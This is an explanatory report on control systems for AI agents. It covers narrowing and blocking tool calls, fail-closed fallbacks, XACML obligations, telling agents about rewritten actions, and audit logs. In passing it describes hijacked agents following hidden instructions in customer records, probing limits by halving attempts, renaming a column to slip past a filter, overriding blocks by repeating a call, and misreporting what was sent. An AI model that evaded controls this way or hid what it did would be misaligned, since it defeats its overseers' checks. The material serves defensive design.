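A time limit makes the question answerable, but if the program may run for an hour, a gatekeeper that is always right must take roughly an hour to check some programs. In the worst case, it does no better than running the program in an isolated environment.

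The theorem matters for deciding whether a call is boundable, because it means that a control system cannot always find the limits of a script's effects by reading the code. It has little bearing on the spreadsheet email, whose recipient, rows and columns the system can list. The theorem concerns approving a program unchanged, and Pérez-Acle notes that monitoring or rewriting the program falls outside it.

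Ordinary scripts may rarely cause this problem. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe program whose behaviour could be determined. The hard cases are programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. A company can protect itself by approving only a few recognizable forms of program and rejecting the rest, though this also rejects some safe ones. Similarly, it can use fixed rules to narrow common cases, such as row limits and named columns, and not narrow anything else.

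### Where meaning matters

Some policies can't be written as a list of column names. Suppose a cell in the delivery notes reads "Side gate code 4471. Speak slowly, she is hard of hearing." The contractor needs the second sentence but shouldn't see the first. A fixed rule could delete any sentence with a four-digit number, but it would miss "the code is her birth year" and remove a sentence that mentions the house at 1200 Mill Road. A language model would probably handle all three correctly. Anand and colleagues make a similar argument for their labeler, that fixed checks can't interpret free text.

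A control system can use a model here without giving it full control. The model marks sentences for removal, and ordinary software deletes them, confirms that nothing new has appeared, checks the result against the whole policy and saves it. An attacker who fools the model might get it to leave a door code in place, but could not use it to add a recipient or restore the dates of birth that a fixed rule had already removed. The software still cannot verify that every door code is gone, because that requires judging what the text means. If missing one door code would be serious, the company should drop the whole column.

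The flexibility of a model doesn't always pay off, as Yu and colleagues found in simulated banking tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill itself. An attacker could have planted a false number in the same place. NOMOS allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before, so it refuses the real bill along with the fake one. They compared it with Progent, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request:

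| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Progent's policies were sometimes too narrow for the task and sometimes failed to restrict the recipient at all. With only 16 tasks, the 8.3-point difference between the two systems in the last column could be chance, but the results don't suggest that policies written for each request preserved more useful work. Both systems only allow or block calls, so the comparison doesn't test a model's ability to edit a message.

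### Offering no alternative

Fatmi leaves rewriting out of Faramesh, which avoids the question of who should do it. Faramesh can permit, defer or deny an action, but it doesn't suggest alternatives. If it denies the support agent's email, the agent has to come up with the three-column version and submit it as a new action with its own digital fingerprint. Faramesh therefore never has to choose among acceptable replacements, and it can't send an email that nobody proposed. But the agent may not think of a smaller version, or may keep submitting the one that was denied.

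Even Faramesh has to interpret the agent's requests. Before deciding whether to allow a request, it converts it into a standard form, so that "prod" and "production" count as the same place to install software. This stops an agent from evading a rule by rewording its request, but if the software treats two different actions as the same, permission for one also permits the other. In one of Fatmi's examples, an email whose text is "ok" followed by a space gets the same fingerprint as an email without the space. The space makes no difference to someone reading the email, but a trailing space in a password or file name could matter.

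## What should happen when no narrower action can be computed?

Narrowing an action can fail in several ways. The company may have no rule for that kind of action, or the software that applies the rule may be down. The narrower version may still break the policy, or the tool that carries it out may be unable to enforce a condition. Blocking the original action is usually the safest response, but blocking can also do harm, so the company has to decide in advance how to handle each kind of failure.

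### The fallback procedure

A single procedure can cover all of these failures. This sketch applies to an action that the policy forbids in its full form but permits the control system to narrow:

```
narrow(action):
    smaller = apply_fixed_rules(action)
    require effects(smaller) ⊆ effects(action)
    require permissions(smaller) ⊆ permissions(action)
    require smaller meets the task's minimum
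    require policy.check(smaller) = ALLOW
    require the tool can enforce every condition on smaller
    run exactly smaller

if any line before "run" fails, crashes or times out:
    if a reviewer has authority over the problem
       and can answer before the deadline:
        escalate(action)
    else:
        enter the safe state for this action   (normally: deny)
```

Every "require" line needs a clear yes. The procedure fails closed because an error or a timeout counts as a no.

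The check on the tool catches a problem that the policy check can miss. The policy might allow the phone list to be sent only if the email is encrypted, but some email tools send plain text when the recipient has no encryption key. The policy check would approve the encrypted email, and the tool would then send it unencrypted.

Suppose the company narrows attachments with two filters, and the one that deletes columns is down. The other, which keeps only the rows for late deliveries, still cuts the spreadsheet from 4,000 rows to 300. The result has 3,600 cells instead of 48,000, passes both subset tests and includes every name and phone number the contractor needs. But it also includes 300 dates of birth, so the policy check rejects it. Carelessly written software would skip the broken filter and send the row filter's output because it is smaller than what the agent proposed.

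A reviewer can't approve the 3,600 cells if company policy bars everyone from sending dates of birth to outsiders. She could delete the nine columns by hand and submit the result as a new email, which the control system would check from the beginning. If nobody can do this before the contractor starts work, the control system denies the email. The agent may still be able to finish the task by querying the customer database again for only three columns, which makes the column filter unnecessary. If the filter is likely to be working again within minutes, the control system can defer the email and retry a few times before asking a reviewer.

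A filter that crashes halfway is more dangerous than one that never starts. If it edits the attachment in place and stops after 150 of the 300 rows, the remaining rows still contain dates of birth. The filter should write its output to a new file, and the control system should attach that file only when the filter reports that it finished.

### Permission with conditions attached

Access-control engineers adopted a similar rule long before AI agents. XACML is an access-policy language published by OASIS, an industry standards body. It separates the decision point, which evaluates the policy, from the enforcement point, which guards the data. When the decision point returns "Permit", it can attach obligations, which are actions the enforcement point must take when granting access, such as writing a log entry. Under version 3.0, the enforcement point may then grant access "only if it understands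 and it can and will discharge those obligations".

XACML defines no standard obligations, so the policy's author and the enforcement point's operator must agree on what an instruction such as "remove sensitive columns" means. An enforcement point that doesn't recognize the instruction must not grant access. If the column filter is broken, the enforcement point recognizes the obligation but can't carry it out. For nonessential conditions, a policy can attach "advice" instead, which the enforcement point may ignore.

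However, the standard describes three kinds of enforcement point, and they treat failures differently:

| Response from the decision point | Base | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit, and every obligation is possible | Grants access | Grants access | Grants access |
| Permit, but an obligation is impossible | Doesn't grant access | Refuses | Grants access |
| Deny, but an obligation is impossible | Unclear | Refuses | Grants access |
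| No decision, because of an error or because no policy applies | Undefined | Refuses | Grants access |

If the column filter were down, a permit-biased enforcement point would send the spreadsheet with its dates of birth, even though the policy allowed the email only if the filter ran. It would even override a denial that required notifying a manager if the notification failed. This behaviour contradicts a summary elsewhere in the standard, which requires every conforming enforcement point to deny access unless it can carry out all the obligations. The wording for the base version is also awkward, because it has the enforcement point deny access "only if" it can discharge the obligations that accompany the denial. A company that wants the strict behaviour should therefore ask for a deny-biased enforcement point, not just one that conforms to XACML.

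Even a deny-biased enforcement point may reformulate the request and resubmit it. This allows another attempt at narrowing, as long as the decision point evaluates the new version.

The company should log what the enforcement point did as well as what the decision point decided. *RE: XACML 3.0 Obligations*, a 2012 reply to a student on a mailing list for XACML users, explains that the decision remains "Permit" even when a failed obligation stops the enforcement point from granting access. The decision point cannot detect the failure, so its log would show a permit for an email that nobody received, and an investigator could count that email as a leak.

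### Failed obligations in the Unified Policy Architecture

Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, apply the same idea to AI agents. Their design, from the vendor SuperAgentX AI, returns one of three decisions (Allow, Deny or Approve, which waits for a person) along with an ordered list of obligations. Separate programs called plugins carry out many of these, for example by removing personal data from text before a language model receives it. Each request then has one of four outcomes:

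- Executed: the decision was Allow and every obligation succeeded.
- Blocked: the decision was Deny.
- PendingApproval: the decision was Approve.
- Failed: the system could not complete a mandatory obligation.

If the policy allowed the spreadsheet email only if a plugin deleted nine columns, and the plugin was down, the system would record the outcome as Failed. It records denials as Blocked, so this kind of outage can be distinguished from a denial.

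The definitions don't cover the case where an optional obligation fails. The outcome can't be Executed, because that requires every obligation to succeed, or Failed, because that requires a mandatory one to fail. The paper's sample policy for redacting text names two plugins and their settings but has no field that marks either as mandatory, so it doesn't resolve this case. XACML's distinction between obligations and advice would.

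The timing of obligations is another difficulty. Raghav and colleagues say that the system carries out obligations before an allowed action continues, but also that some may run after it has finished. The system could then return an outcome of Failed when the email has already been sent. Any obligation that narrows the action therefore has to run first, and only tasks such as sending a notification can safely wait.

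A redaction plugin can report success and still leave personal data in the text. The design records separately whether a plugin ran successfully and whether it changed anything. If a redaction plugin ran but changed nothing, the text may have contained no personal data, or the plugin may have missed some. In the paper's example, the redacted text goes to the language model without a second policy check.

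The policy engine returned the expected decision in all nine published tests, but none involved a failed obligation, and the researchers acknowledge that companies will need explicit rules for plugins that fail. In the speed tests, a plugin that scans for passwords and keys added less than a hundredth of a millisecond, but the one that finds personal data took 2.4 seconds on average, with a median of 2.2. A two-second deadline would have cut off at least half of the personal-data runs, which could have triggered those rules. The researchers call the plugin timings preliminary, partly because the software may have been loading during the test.

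### Different rules for different components

Losing a control system's log is a different problem from losing its policy engine. Two small projects have published failure rules for each component of their systems. One is AegisAgent, whose *Fail-closed behavior guide* describes a gateway that checks agents' tool calls. The other is the similarly named but separate AEGIS engine, whose risk bands include a range for constrained actions.

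| What fails | AegisAgent | AEGIS engine |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway or policy engine | Blocks every call, including reads | Escalates |
| Risk scoring | No separate rule | Escalates |
| Audit log | Blocks changes and high-risk actions if the queue for log events is full, but low-risk reads continue | Denies, unless a working buffer can hold the records |
| Policy file | Refuses to start if it can't read the file | Denies everything except emergency capabilities |
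| Time limit or database | Blocks every call after a database error | Escalates or denies if a check takes too long, with a target limit of 250 milliseconds |

AegisAgent's design record *ADR-0005* (2026) rejects letting actions through during an outage and sending an alert. This would have kept agents working, but an attacker who caused an outage, or waited for one, could have acted without any checks. The developers accept that the gateway blocks legitimate work when it is down, and conclude that its reliability matters more than it would for ordinary business software.

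The guide's table lets low-risk reads continue when the log queue is full, but not when the database returns errors or the gateway is unreachable. Its closing summary suggests that these reads may continue when any dependency fails, including the database, so an operator who relied on it might wrongly expect agents to keep looking up orders during an outage. The guide also says that a test backs each row of the table, but it lists none for a full log queue.

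Letting reads continue can also expose personal data. The support agent's first query gave it 4,000 people's details without changing the customer database, and sending the spreadsheet doesn't change any customer record either. The exception for reads is safe only if the company classifies disclosing personal data as high-risk, even when the action alters nothing.

Tannenbaum's AEGIS rules have a different weakness. If the policy engine goes down, they send each request to a person or a higher authority. Fifty agents that each propose ten actions a minute would generate 5,000 requests in a ten-minute outage. Reviewers would either fall far behind or approve requests without reading them, and they would lack the engine that normally identifies which rules apply. During a general outage, it is more practical to escalate only a short list of urgent actions and block or defer the rest.

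Logging has its own rule because an agent can act correctly without a log, but nobody can establish afterwards what it did. A temporary buffer lets work continue until the main log returns. Tannenbaum also requires the engine to store each record durably before it reports success, so the buffer would have to survive a crash. Records held only in memory would be lost in the kind of incident that investigators want to reconstruct.

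### Falling back to a weaker checker

When the main checker is down, the control system can also use a simpler one. *Verifying Graceful Degradation in a Distributed Malware-Detection System with SPIN* (Aldea and Prelipcean, 2026) studies this arrangement in antivirus software, using a model based on a production system at the security company Bitdefender. A program on each computer collects information about a file and sends it to a server to check whether the file is malicious. If the server doesn't respond in time, the program tries an older server. If that also times out, the program scans the file itself against a reduced list of known malware. If the verdict is "malicious", the program then blocks, quarantines or disinfects the file.

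The researchers wrote a simplified model of this process and checked it with SPIN, a tool that explores every state a model can reach. They proved six properties:

- The program never acts against a harmless file.
- It acts at most once for each scan.
- It uses the local scan only after both servers have timed out.
- Every scan ends with a verdict.
- If either server supplies the verdict on a malicious file, that verdict is "malicious".
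- A malicious file escapes only if the program has fallen back to the local scan.

In the model behind these proofs, both servers are always right when they answer, the local scan may miss malware but never flags a harmless file, and no messages get lost. Under these assumptions, the proofs show that the fallback logic doesn't introduce mistakes of its own. They don't show how accurate Bitdefender's detectors are, and because the model has no clock, they don't show that a verdict arrives within any particular time. The researchers checked the model rather than the production code.

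The proofs also cover only small, fixed arrangements. One computer running one scan produced 6,168 states, while two computers sharing the servers produced about 22 million. A search with two computers, each running two scans, ran out of memory before it finished.

A control system for agents shouldn't copy the last step of this chain, where a malicious file runs if the local scan, the weakest checker, misses it. That may be reasonable for antivirus software, since blocking every file during a server outage would make computers unusable. But the support agent's backup checker should risk blocking harmless emails rather than approving dangerous ones. For example, while the service that labels personal data is down, a short program could approve only emails to colleagues that follow a standard template and have no attachment. It would approve the email with one order number and hold the spreadsheet.

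The way the model handles late replies is worth copying. It numbers each attempt and discards any reply to an attempt that the program has abandoned. Without this rule, an agent could submit one spreadsheet for labelling, give up when the labelling service timed out and submit another. A late "no personal data" reply about the first spreadsheet might then allow the second to be released.

### When stopping does harm

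Polar Humenn objected to the strict XACML rule in *Obligations rear their ugly head*, a 2004 message to the standard's mailing list. One of the standard's example rules gave a physician access to a record provided that the patient received an email. Humenn asked what would happen if the email system was down. The enforcement point couldn't carry out this obligation, so it would have to refuse access, and a surgeon might be unable to see an X-ray during an operation.

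A reply on the list, *Re: Obligations rear their ugly head*, defended the rule. Organizations that exchange policies need predictable results, which they won't get if each enforcement point chooses which obligations to ignore. The reply added that the standard deliberately doesn't specify when an obligation must be carried out. A later message about XACML 3.0 obligations said that the user defines what an obligation to send an email means. A hospital could therefore define it as queuing the email, which works even when the mail server is down. This solves the X-ray problem without weakening the rule, but it wouldn't help with the spreadsheet, because the dates of birth must be deleted before the email is sent.

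Failing closed can also block an action meant to prevent harm. In one of Raghav and colleagues' sample policies, an agent at a gas terminal may stop a transfer immediately if a sensor detects a leak and the system has validated the sensor. Restarting the transfer requires a supervisor's approval. This makes sense because stopping is normally safer. But if the leak damaged the equipment that validates the sensor, the rule would no longer apply, and by default the design denies any action that no rule allows. Unless another policy covered this case, the control system would block the agent from stopping the transfer.

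Their banking policy has a similar problem. It lets an agent place a temporary hold on a suspicious transaction and requires a log entry each time. If the company makes the log entry mandatory and the logger fails, the outcome is Failed and the agent can't place the hold, so the suspicious payment may go through. In both examples, the control system would need to treat "stop" and "hold" differently from the actions they prevent.

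For some machines, neither stopping nor continuing as normal is safe. An automated car that loses its main computer on a motorway still has to steer. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it keeps performing its essential functions after a fault, usually by using a backup. The car's backup might not be able to complete the journey, but it could hold the lane, slow down and pull over. This is graceful degradation in the reliability engineer's sense, and it needs spare equipment that doesn't share the original fault.

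Frequent blocks also tempt people to remove the safeguard. Humenn wrote that he would not deploy a conforming enforcement point, although he might still use the part of XACML that makes decisions. This is only one engineer's reaction, but it shows how a rule that is safe in theory can leave a hospital with no enforcement. Extra reviews create similar pressure. In Bhadane and colleagues' test, rechecking old approvals nearly tripled the number of actions sent to a person, and a company facing that increase may be tempted to raise its thresholds.

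### Safe states, reviewers and deadlines

A better answer to these objections than failing open is to choose a safe state for each kind of action before anything goes wrong. For most actions the safe state is denial, but it can also be a hold, a fixed substitute or a handover to a backup. These examples show how the choice might differ:

| Proposed action | If the checks can't finish | If nobody responds by the deadline |
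|---|---|---|
| Email customer data to a contractor | Hold the email | Cancel it |
| Page a hospital doctor | Send a standard message to the doctor on call | Page the next doctor on the list |
| Pay a suspicious invoice | Hold the payment | Return the invoice to the person who submitted it |
| Continue a gas transfer after a leak alarm | Stop the transfer | Keep it stopped until a supervisor approves a restart |

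The deadline should depend on the task. If the contractor starts phoning at 9 a.m. and a review takes 15 minutes, an escalation at 8:55 is too late. The company also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. Raghav and colleagues let each organization choose whether to end the action or leave it on hold when an approval request times out. An indefinite hold is a poor choice for the spreadsheet, because the employee may believe the email is still on its way while 300 customers wait for a call.

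Hospitals can handle the X-ray case with "break-glass" access, an emergency permission that staff can use without the normal approval but have to justify afterwards. Tannenbaum's engine keeps such capabilities available when its policy files are corrupt. Only a person should invoke them, because an attacker could plant text that persuades an agent there is an emergency.

A safe state is useful only if it still works when other parts have failed. The standard page to a doctor shouldn't depend on the language model, the labelling service or a fresh policy check, and a copy of the on-call list should be available offline. Tannenbaum requires developers to test the engine by deliberately making its policy, risk and audit components fail. An equivalent test for the support agent would be to switch off the column filter, propose the spreadsheet email and confirm that no dates of birth reach the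 contractor's inbox.

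## Should the agent and the user be told about the change?

Suppose every part of the control system works, and the contractor receives 300 rows and three columns instead of the full spreadsheet the agent proposed sending. If the control system doesn't notify the agent of the change, the agent will probably report that it sent the full spreadsheet. The employee will then expect the contractor to have the customers' addresses, and neither the employee nor the contractor will know why they are missing.

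Silent narrowing can do more damage when the action is a query, because the agent reasons from the result. If the control system had limited the agent's first database query to the 300 late deliveries without notifying the agent, the result would have contained only affected customers. If the employee had then asked what share of customers were affected, the agent could have answered 100 percent.

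### A correct answer to a different question

Database researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. Suppose an employee may see only her own record in a salary table, and she asks the database for the company's average salary. The system adds a condition to her query:

```
She asks:         SELECT AVG(salary) FROM employees
The system runs:  SELECT AVG(salary) FROM employees
                  WHERE employee_id = (her own ID)
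```

The answer is her own salary. That is the correct average of the one record she is allowed to see, but she will mistake it for the average of the whole company.

Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004), in *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control*, called this approach the Truman model, after *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his home town is a television set. If D is the whole database, Dᵤ is the part the user may see and Q is her query, she asks for Q(D) and receives Q(Dᵤ). In an example from Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues (2006), *Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model*, a student called Alice asks for the highest grade in her database course. The system returns the highest grade Alice herself received, so she may think she is top of the class.

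Filtering can also produce a misleading empty result. *Access Control by Query Modification* (Byun, 2004), a set of seminar slides, traces the technique to a 1974 paper by Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong. In one example, Smith, who may see only his own record, asks for Jones's salary. The system adds a condition to his query that the name must be Smith. No record matches both names, so Smith gets an empty result, just as he would if Jones didn't work there.

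In another of Byun's examples, Adam is allowed to see only the salaries in the toy department, but the system doesn't restrict averages over the whole table. If Adam asks for the average salary, he gets the company's average. If he asks for the average salary of everyone whose name comes after "AAAAA" in the alphabet, which excludes nobody, he gets the toy department's average. The two queries should return the same number, and Adam can't tell from the results why they don't.

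A system can filter what users read without telling them, but still report an error when it blocks a write. Byun describes a feature of Oracle's database software that adds such conditions automatically. In the example, a user who asks for every row in a table gets only the rows she owns, with no warning. She finds out about the policy only when she tries to add a row that belongs to somebody else and the database refuses.

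### The validity test

Rizvi and colleagues proposed a non-Truman model, in which the system either runs a query exactly as the user wrote it or rejects it and tells her so. To decide, the system uses authorization views, which are saved queries that define what each user may see. A query Q is valid if somebody could write another query, Q′, that uses only the user's views and gives the same answer as Q. The test comes in two strengths:

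- Q is unconditionally valid if Q′ gives the same answer whatever data the database contains.
- Q is conditionally valid if Q′ gives the same answer for every possible database in which the user's views would look as they do now.

The employee's query for the average salary fails both versions. Two companies could have identical records for her but pay her colleagues different amounts. Her view would be the same in both, but the averages would differ, so no query over her view can give the right answer for both. A query for her own salary is unconditionally valid.

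Byun illustrates conditional validity with a policy that lets students see the average grade in any course with more than 10 students. A query for the average in course 101 is valid only if the course is that large. A student whose query is rejected learns that the course is small, but she could have worked that out because it is missing from the averages she is allowed to see.

The test is hard to automate. Kanza and colleagues note that checking whether a query can be answered from a set of views can take a very long time, and that for some query languages no program can do so in every case. A practical checker that never accepts an invalid query may therefore have to reject some valid ones.

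The non-Truman model would forbid an agent's control system from narrowing a query whenever that changed the answer. This is stricter than necessary if the system can label the answer as partial. Every row in a partial list of late deliveries also belongs in the full list, so the employee can use the rows she gets as long as she knows that some are missing. But a partial average, ranking or count can be wrong by any amount. Questions about absence, such as which customers have placed no orders, can also get wrong answers, because a hidden order makes a customer look inactive. It is therefore reasonable to narrow and label lists like the late deliveries, but the control system should reject the other kinds of query unless the visible data is enough to answer them.

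### Who has to report a change

Tallam's Modify operation replaces an action with a rewritten one, and the agent continues as if the new version were the original, as in the Truman model. This helps when the original contained an attacker's instructions, since the agent never has to deal with them again. But it leaves the agent with a false record of what it did.

OAuth 2.0, a standard that many web services use to give applications limited access to people's accounts, takes the opposite approach. An application asks for a scope, meaning a list of permissions, and the service may grant less than it asked for. The specification, RFC 6749, requires the service to state the granted scope whenever it differs from the requested one. The service may leave the scope out if the two are the same, so if the response doesn't list a scope, the application can assume it got the permissions it requested.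 Suppose the support agent's software requests permission to read and send email but receives permission only to read. It can tell the employee at the start that it can't email the contractor, instead of finding out after preparing the list.

The OAuth rule covers permissions rather than individual actions, and the notice goes to the application, which might not pass it on to a person. A comparable rule for agents would require the control system to report the action that ran whenever it differed from the one the agent proposed.

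Current agent designs don't always include such a rule. *Permission Decision*, a page from a draft standard for agent tools, says that an "allow" verdict may include an updated input, feedback or both, but it doesn't require feedback when the input is updated. A system could therefore follow the draft and still send the three-column email without comment. The page also doesn't specify whether feedback should go to the agent, the user or both.

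In the coding agent Claude Code, hooks can rewrite the arguments of a tool call. It is safer for a hook's developer to test whether the agent and the user will notice the change than to assume they will. The developer can have the hook change a harmless value, such as a file name, then ask the agent what it did and check what the user's screen shows. If the agent's answer or the screen still gives the old name, the hook needs to report the change in some other way, or deny the call and let the agent propose a new one.

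### What agents do after a refusal

Telling an agent about a problem is useful only if the agent responds sensibly. Most of the evidence on this comes from systems that block actions and explain why. An explanation lets the agent try something else, which it would have no reason to do if its action had been silently rewritten.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested *Sapien*, a policy engine. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation and writes a policy for that task. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy might require the agent to read the invoices first, then allow only a payment to Acme for an amount that appears on one of them. The agent sees the whole policy in advance. If it proposes a forbidden call, Sapien returns a message that identifies the failed argument and includes the check's code. Sapien doesn't ask the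 user to intervene.

The researchers tested Sapien with two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash) on two sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and each model completed one to five fewer of them with Sapien than with no policy. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks that use more than 600 tools. On 20 of these, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 attempts with Sapien and 45 without it.

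Agents recovered from refusals much more often on the long tasks:

| | Toolathlon | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 108, with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 388, with all four models |
| Blocked calls | 233 | 54 |
| Recovery | The agent resolved 84% of blocks within one retry | An allowed call followed 31% of blocks |

The two recovery figures use slightly different measures, but the gap is large. Tiffany and colleagues explain that blocks on AgentDojo mostly stopped the only action that could have completed the task, such as updating a payment. The agent then repeated the call or gave up, and 11 of the 20 attempts that included a block failed.

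Some of the policies were wrong, and an explanation can't always help the agent work around the error. In one case, the policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" because the user's request mentioned it, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". An agent that reads the check can see the mismatch, but it can't satisfy the policy without asking for a hotel that isn't in the database, so somebody with authority over the policy has to correct it.

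Giving agents the rules in advance can make refusals rare. The researchers also tested a simpler policy that lists which tools the agent may use. On AgentDojo, where the agent saw the list before starting, the policy blocked only one call across all attempts. On Toolathlon, however, an agent that believed it needed a missing tool sometimes kept trying until it reached a limit of 200 retries. The experiment didn't include a version of Sapien that refused calls without explaining why, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

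### Warnings can make correct answers rarer

*AgentLTL*, the framework for checking whether agents follow required procedures, provides a less encouraging result. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of task at five levels of difficulty. The tasks use artificial arithmetic tools and require the agent to call them in a prescribed order, with up to 50 calls in a task. Each model made 360 attempts in each of three settings:

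- No enforcement, with the software scoring the agent's work afterwards.
- Block and warn, in which the software blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent. If the agent's very next call is identical, the software treats it as a deliberate override and lets it through.
- Soft block, in which the software also blocks the call and reports the error, but ends the attempt after three violations of the same rule.

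The compliance score below runs from 0 to 1 and gives the weighted share of the rules that the agent followed.

| Model | Compliance, no enforcement | Compliance, block and warn | Correct answers, no enforcement | Correct answers, block and warn | Correct answers, soft block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
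| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 56% | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 83% | 77% | 60% |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models, but only two gave more correct answers. The paper's discussion says that warnings help most models on both measures, which its figures contradict. The average share of correct answers still rose by about two percentage points because the two gains were large.

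DeepSeek-V4-Pro's task completion fell the most. Without enforcement, it usually reached the right answer while calling the tools in the wrong order, so the warnings probably interrupted a method that worked. The order itself matters for a medical agent that must check for drug interactions before recommending a treatment, and enforcing it could be worth completing fewer tasks. Because the test used arithmetic tools, it doesn't show how many fewer tasks such an agent would complete in practice.

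Ending the attempt was usually worse than warning the agent. Five of the seven models gave their fewest correct answers under soft block, which ended the attempt and left them no chance to recover. But warnings made the work longer, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash making about six more calls per attempt and Gemma-4-26B-A4B about ten more.

Agents overrode the block by repeating the same call after only about 2 percent of the roughly 135,000 violations recorded under block and warn. They usually changed course when warned, but this doesn't show that the next call was any better. The override would be a poor choice for protecting customer data, because a hijacked agent could send the full spreadsheet by proposing it twice.

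Neither experiment measures the effect of rewriting a call without telling the agent. Counting retries wouldn't be informative in such a test, because the agent wouldn't know it had anything to retry. A better measure would be whether the agent's final report matched what the tools had done. The test could compare three versions of the same narrowing, in which the control system sends the agent no notice, a notice only that something was changed, or a full description of the change.

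### What an explanation gives away

The main objection to explaining a change is that it helps an attacker. Suppose a hidden instruction in a customer record has taken over the support agent, and the control system reports that it removed a column because the heading was "date of birth". The agent could rename the column "reference number" and try again. A message that suggests a permitted value, as MENTOR's do, might reveal even more about the limits.

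Hiding the reason gives limited protection, though. If the control system blocks any email whose attachment has too many rows, without explanation, an agent can still find a limit between 1 and 4,000 in about 12 attempts by halving the remaining range each time. If the system instead silently cuts the attachment to the limit, an agent that can open its sent messages could learn the number in one attempt. A cap on attempts therefore does more to stop this kind of probing than a vague message does.

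A good policy should also hold up against somebody who has read it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principles for computer security call this "open design", meaning that a mechanism shouldn't rely on attackers' ignorance of how it works. In Sapien's security tests, the attacker was assumed to control the agent already, and in part of the testing an adversarial model had the policy and searched for a way through it. Sapien's policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of 949 attacks on AgentDojo and 65 percent of 212 attacks on the full set of Toolathlon tasks. These results don't depend on keeping the rules secret. On each benchmark, more than 80 percent of the attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of a text, such as whether a summary was faithful, which a fixed check can't judge.

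The case for secrecy is stronger when the explanation would itself disclose the protected information. Kanza and colleagues describe a company that lets users see its employees and departments, but not who works where. If a user asks who works in a certain department and the system replies that it has removed three names, she learns that three people work there. The same notice in response to a query about one named employee would reveal whether he works in that department. The system should therefore reject both queries with the same message, whatever the data contains. The message can still say that the policy hides who works where, because the policy itself isn't secret.

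These costs suggest different messages for different people. The agent needs to know that its action changed, what ran instead and whether another attempt could succeed. For the spreadsheet, the message could be:

> The email was sent with changes. The attachment contains 300 rows with name, phone number and order number. Company policy doesn't allow other customer data to go to this recipient. Don't resend the email.

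The message describes the result and the kind of rule involved, without listing every heading the filter recognizes. It ends with an instruction because an agent that learns its email went out incomplete may try to send the rest. The agent could ignore that instruction, so the control system has to check any further email against the session's total limit.

The employee needs to know what is missing and whom to ask if the contractor needs it. The control system should tell her, because the agent might leave this out of its summary, and a hijacked agent might do so on purpose. To limit the number of notices, the control system could interrupt her only when a change affects something she asked for. If it removes a column that the agent included by accident, a line in the agent's activity log is enough. The email may also need a line saying that the list covers only late deliveries, so that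 the contractor doesn't mistake it for the full customer list. The policy should supply that line as fixed text, and the control system should check it along with the rest of the narrowed email.

### What to record

An investigator needs more detail than any of these messages contains. Tallam requires a structured record of every decision, in a form that reveals later tampering. For a changed action, the record should let somebody reconstruct what the agent wanted to do, what happened instead and why:

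| Field | Entry for the spreadsheet email |
|---|---|
| Original action | Email to the contractor with 4,000 rows and 12 columns |
| Replacement | The same email with 300 rows and three columns |
| Rule and its source | Limit on customer data sent to outsiders, from company policy |
| Policy version | The exact version in force when the system made the decision |
| Other inputs | The saved list of late deliveries that the filter used |
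| Result | Sent, failed or unknown, with the mail server's message number |
| Notices | What the control system told the agent and the employee, and when |

The source of the rule matters because several people may be able to set one. *Permission Decision* recommends keeping a record of whether a rule came from the user's settings, the project, the company's policy, the current session or another source. If the employee had set the 300-row limit herself for an earlier task, she could remove it, but she couldn't remove a limit set by the company. The draft also says that a system should record an automated classifier's part in a decision, including its confidence and its reason, instead of leaving it hidden.

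Storing the original action creates a privacy problem, because the log would then contain the 4,000 people's details that the control system kept out of the email. One solution is to keep the original spreadsheet in restricted storage for a fixed period and put only its digital fingerprint in the main log. After the company deletes the spreadsheet, it can still use the fingerprint to check whether a leaked file is an exact copy. But it can't recreate the spreadsheet from the fingerprint, so it can no longer replay the decision under a different policy.

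The record should also link each attempt to the ones before it. Five blocked emails with 4,000, 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 250 rows look like separate mistakes if an investigator sees them one at a time, but together they suggest that the agent was searching for the limit.

The control system should log the decision before the action runs and add the result afterwards. If it crashes between the two entries, the result stays "unknown", and somebody has to check the mail server before the agent sends the list again.

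## When should permissions be narrowed for the rest of a session?

When an agent's emails keep shrinking, suggesting that it is searching for the limit, the company has reason to distrust the agent, even if the control system handled every email correctly. Narrowing one email doesn't affect the next. Session-level narrowing, such as Tallam's Narrow operation, removes permissions from the agent, so a tighter limit applies to everything it proposes afterwards.

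### A risky action or a suspect agent

If the support agent attached the full spreadsheet because it misjudged what the contractor needed, deleting nine columns fixes the problem. But if it was following an instruction hidden in a customer record to send everything, that instruction stays in the text the model reads before each step, even after the columns are deleted, and can influence the next query, email or refund.

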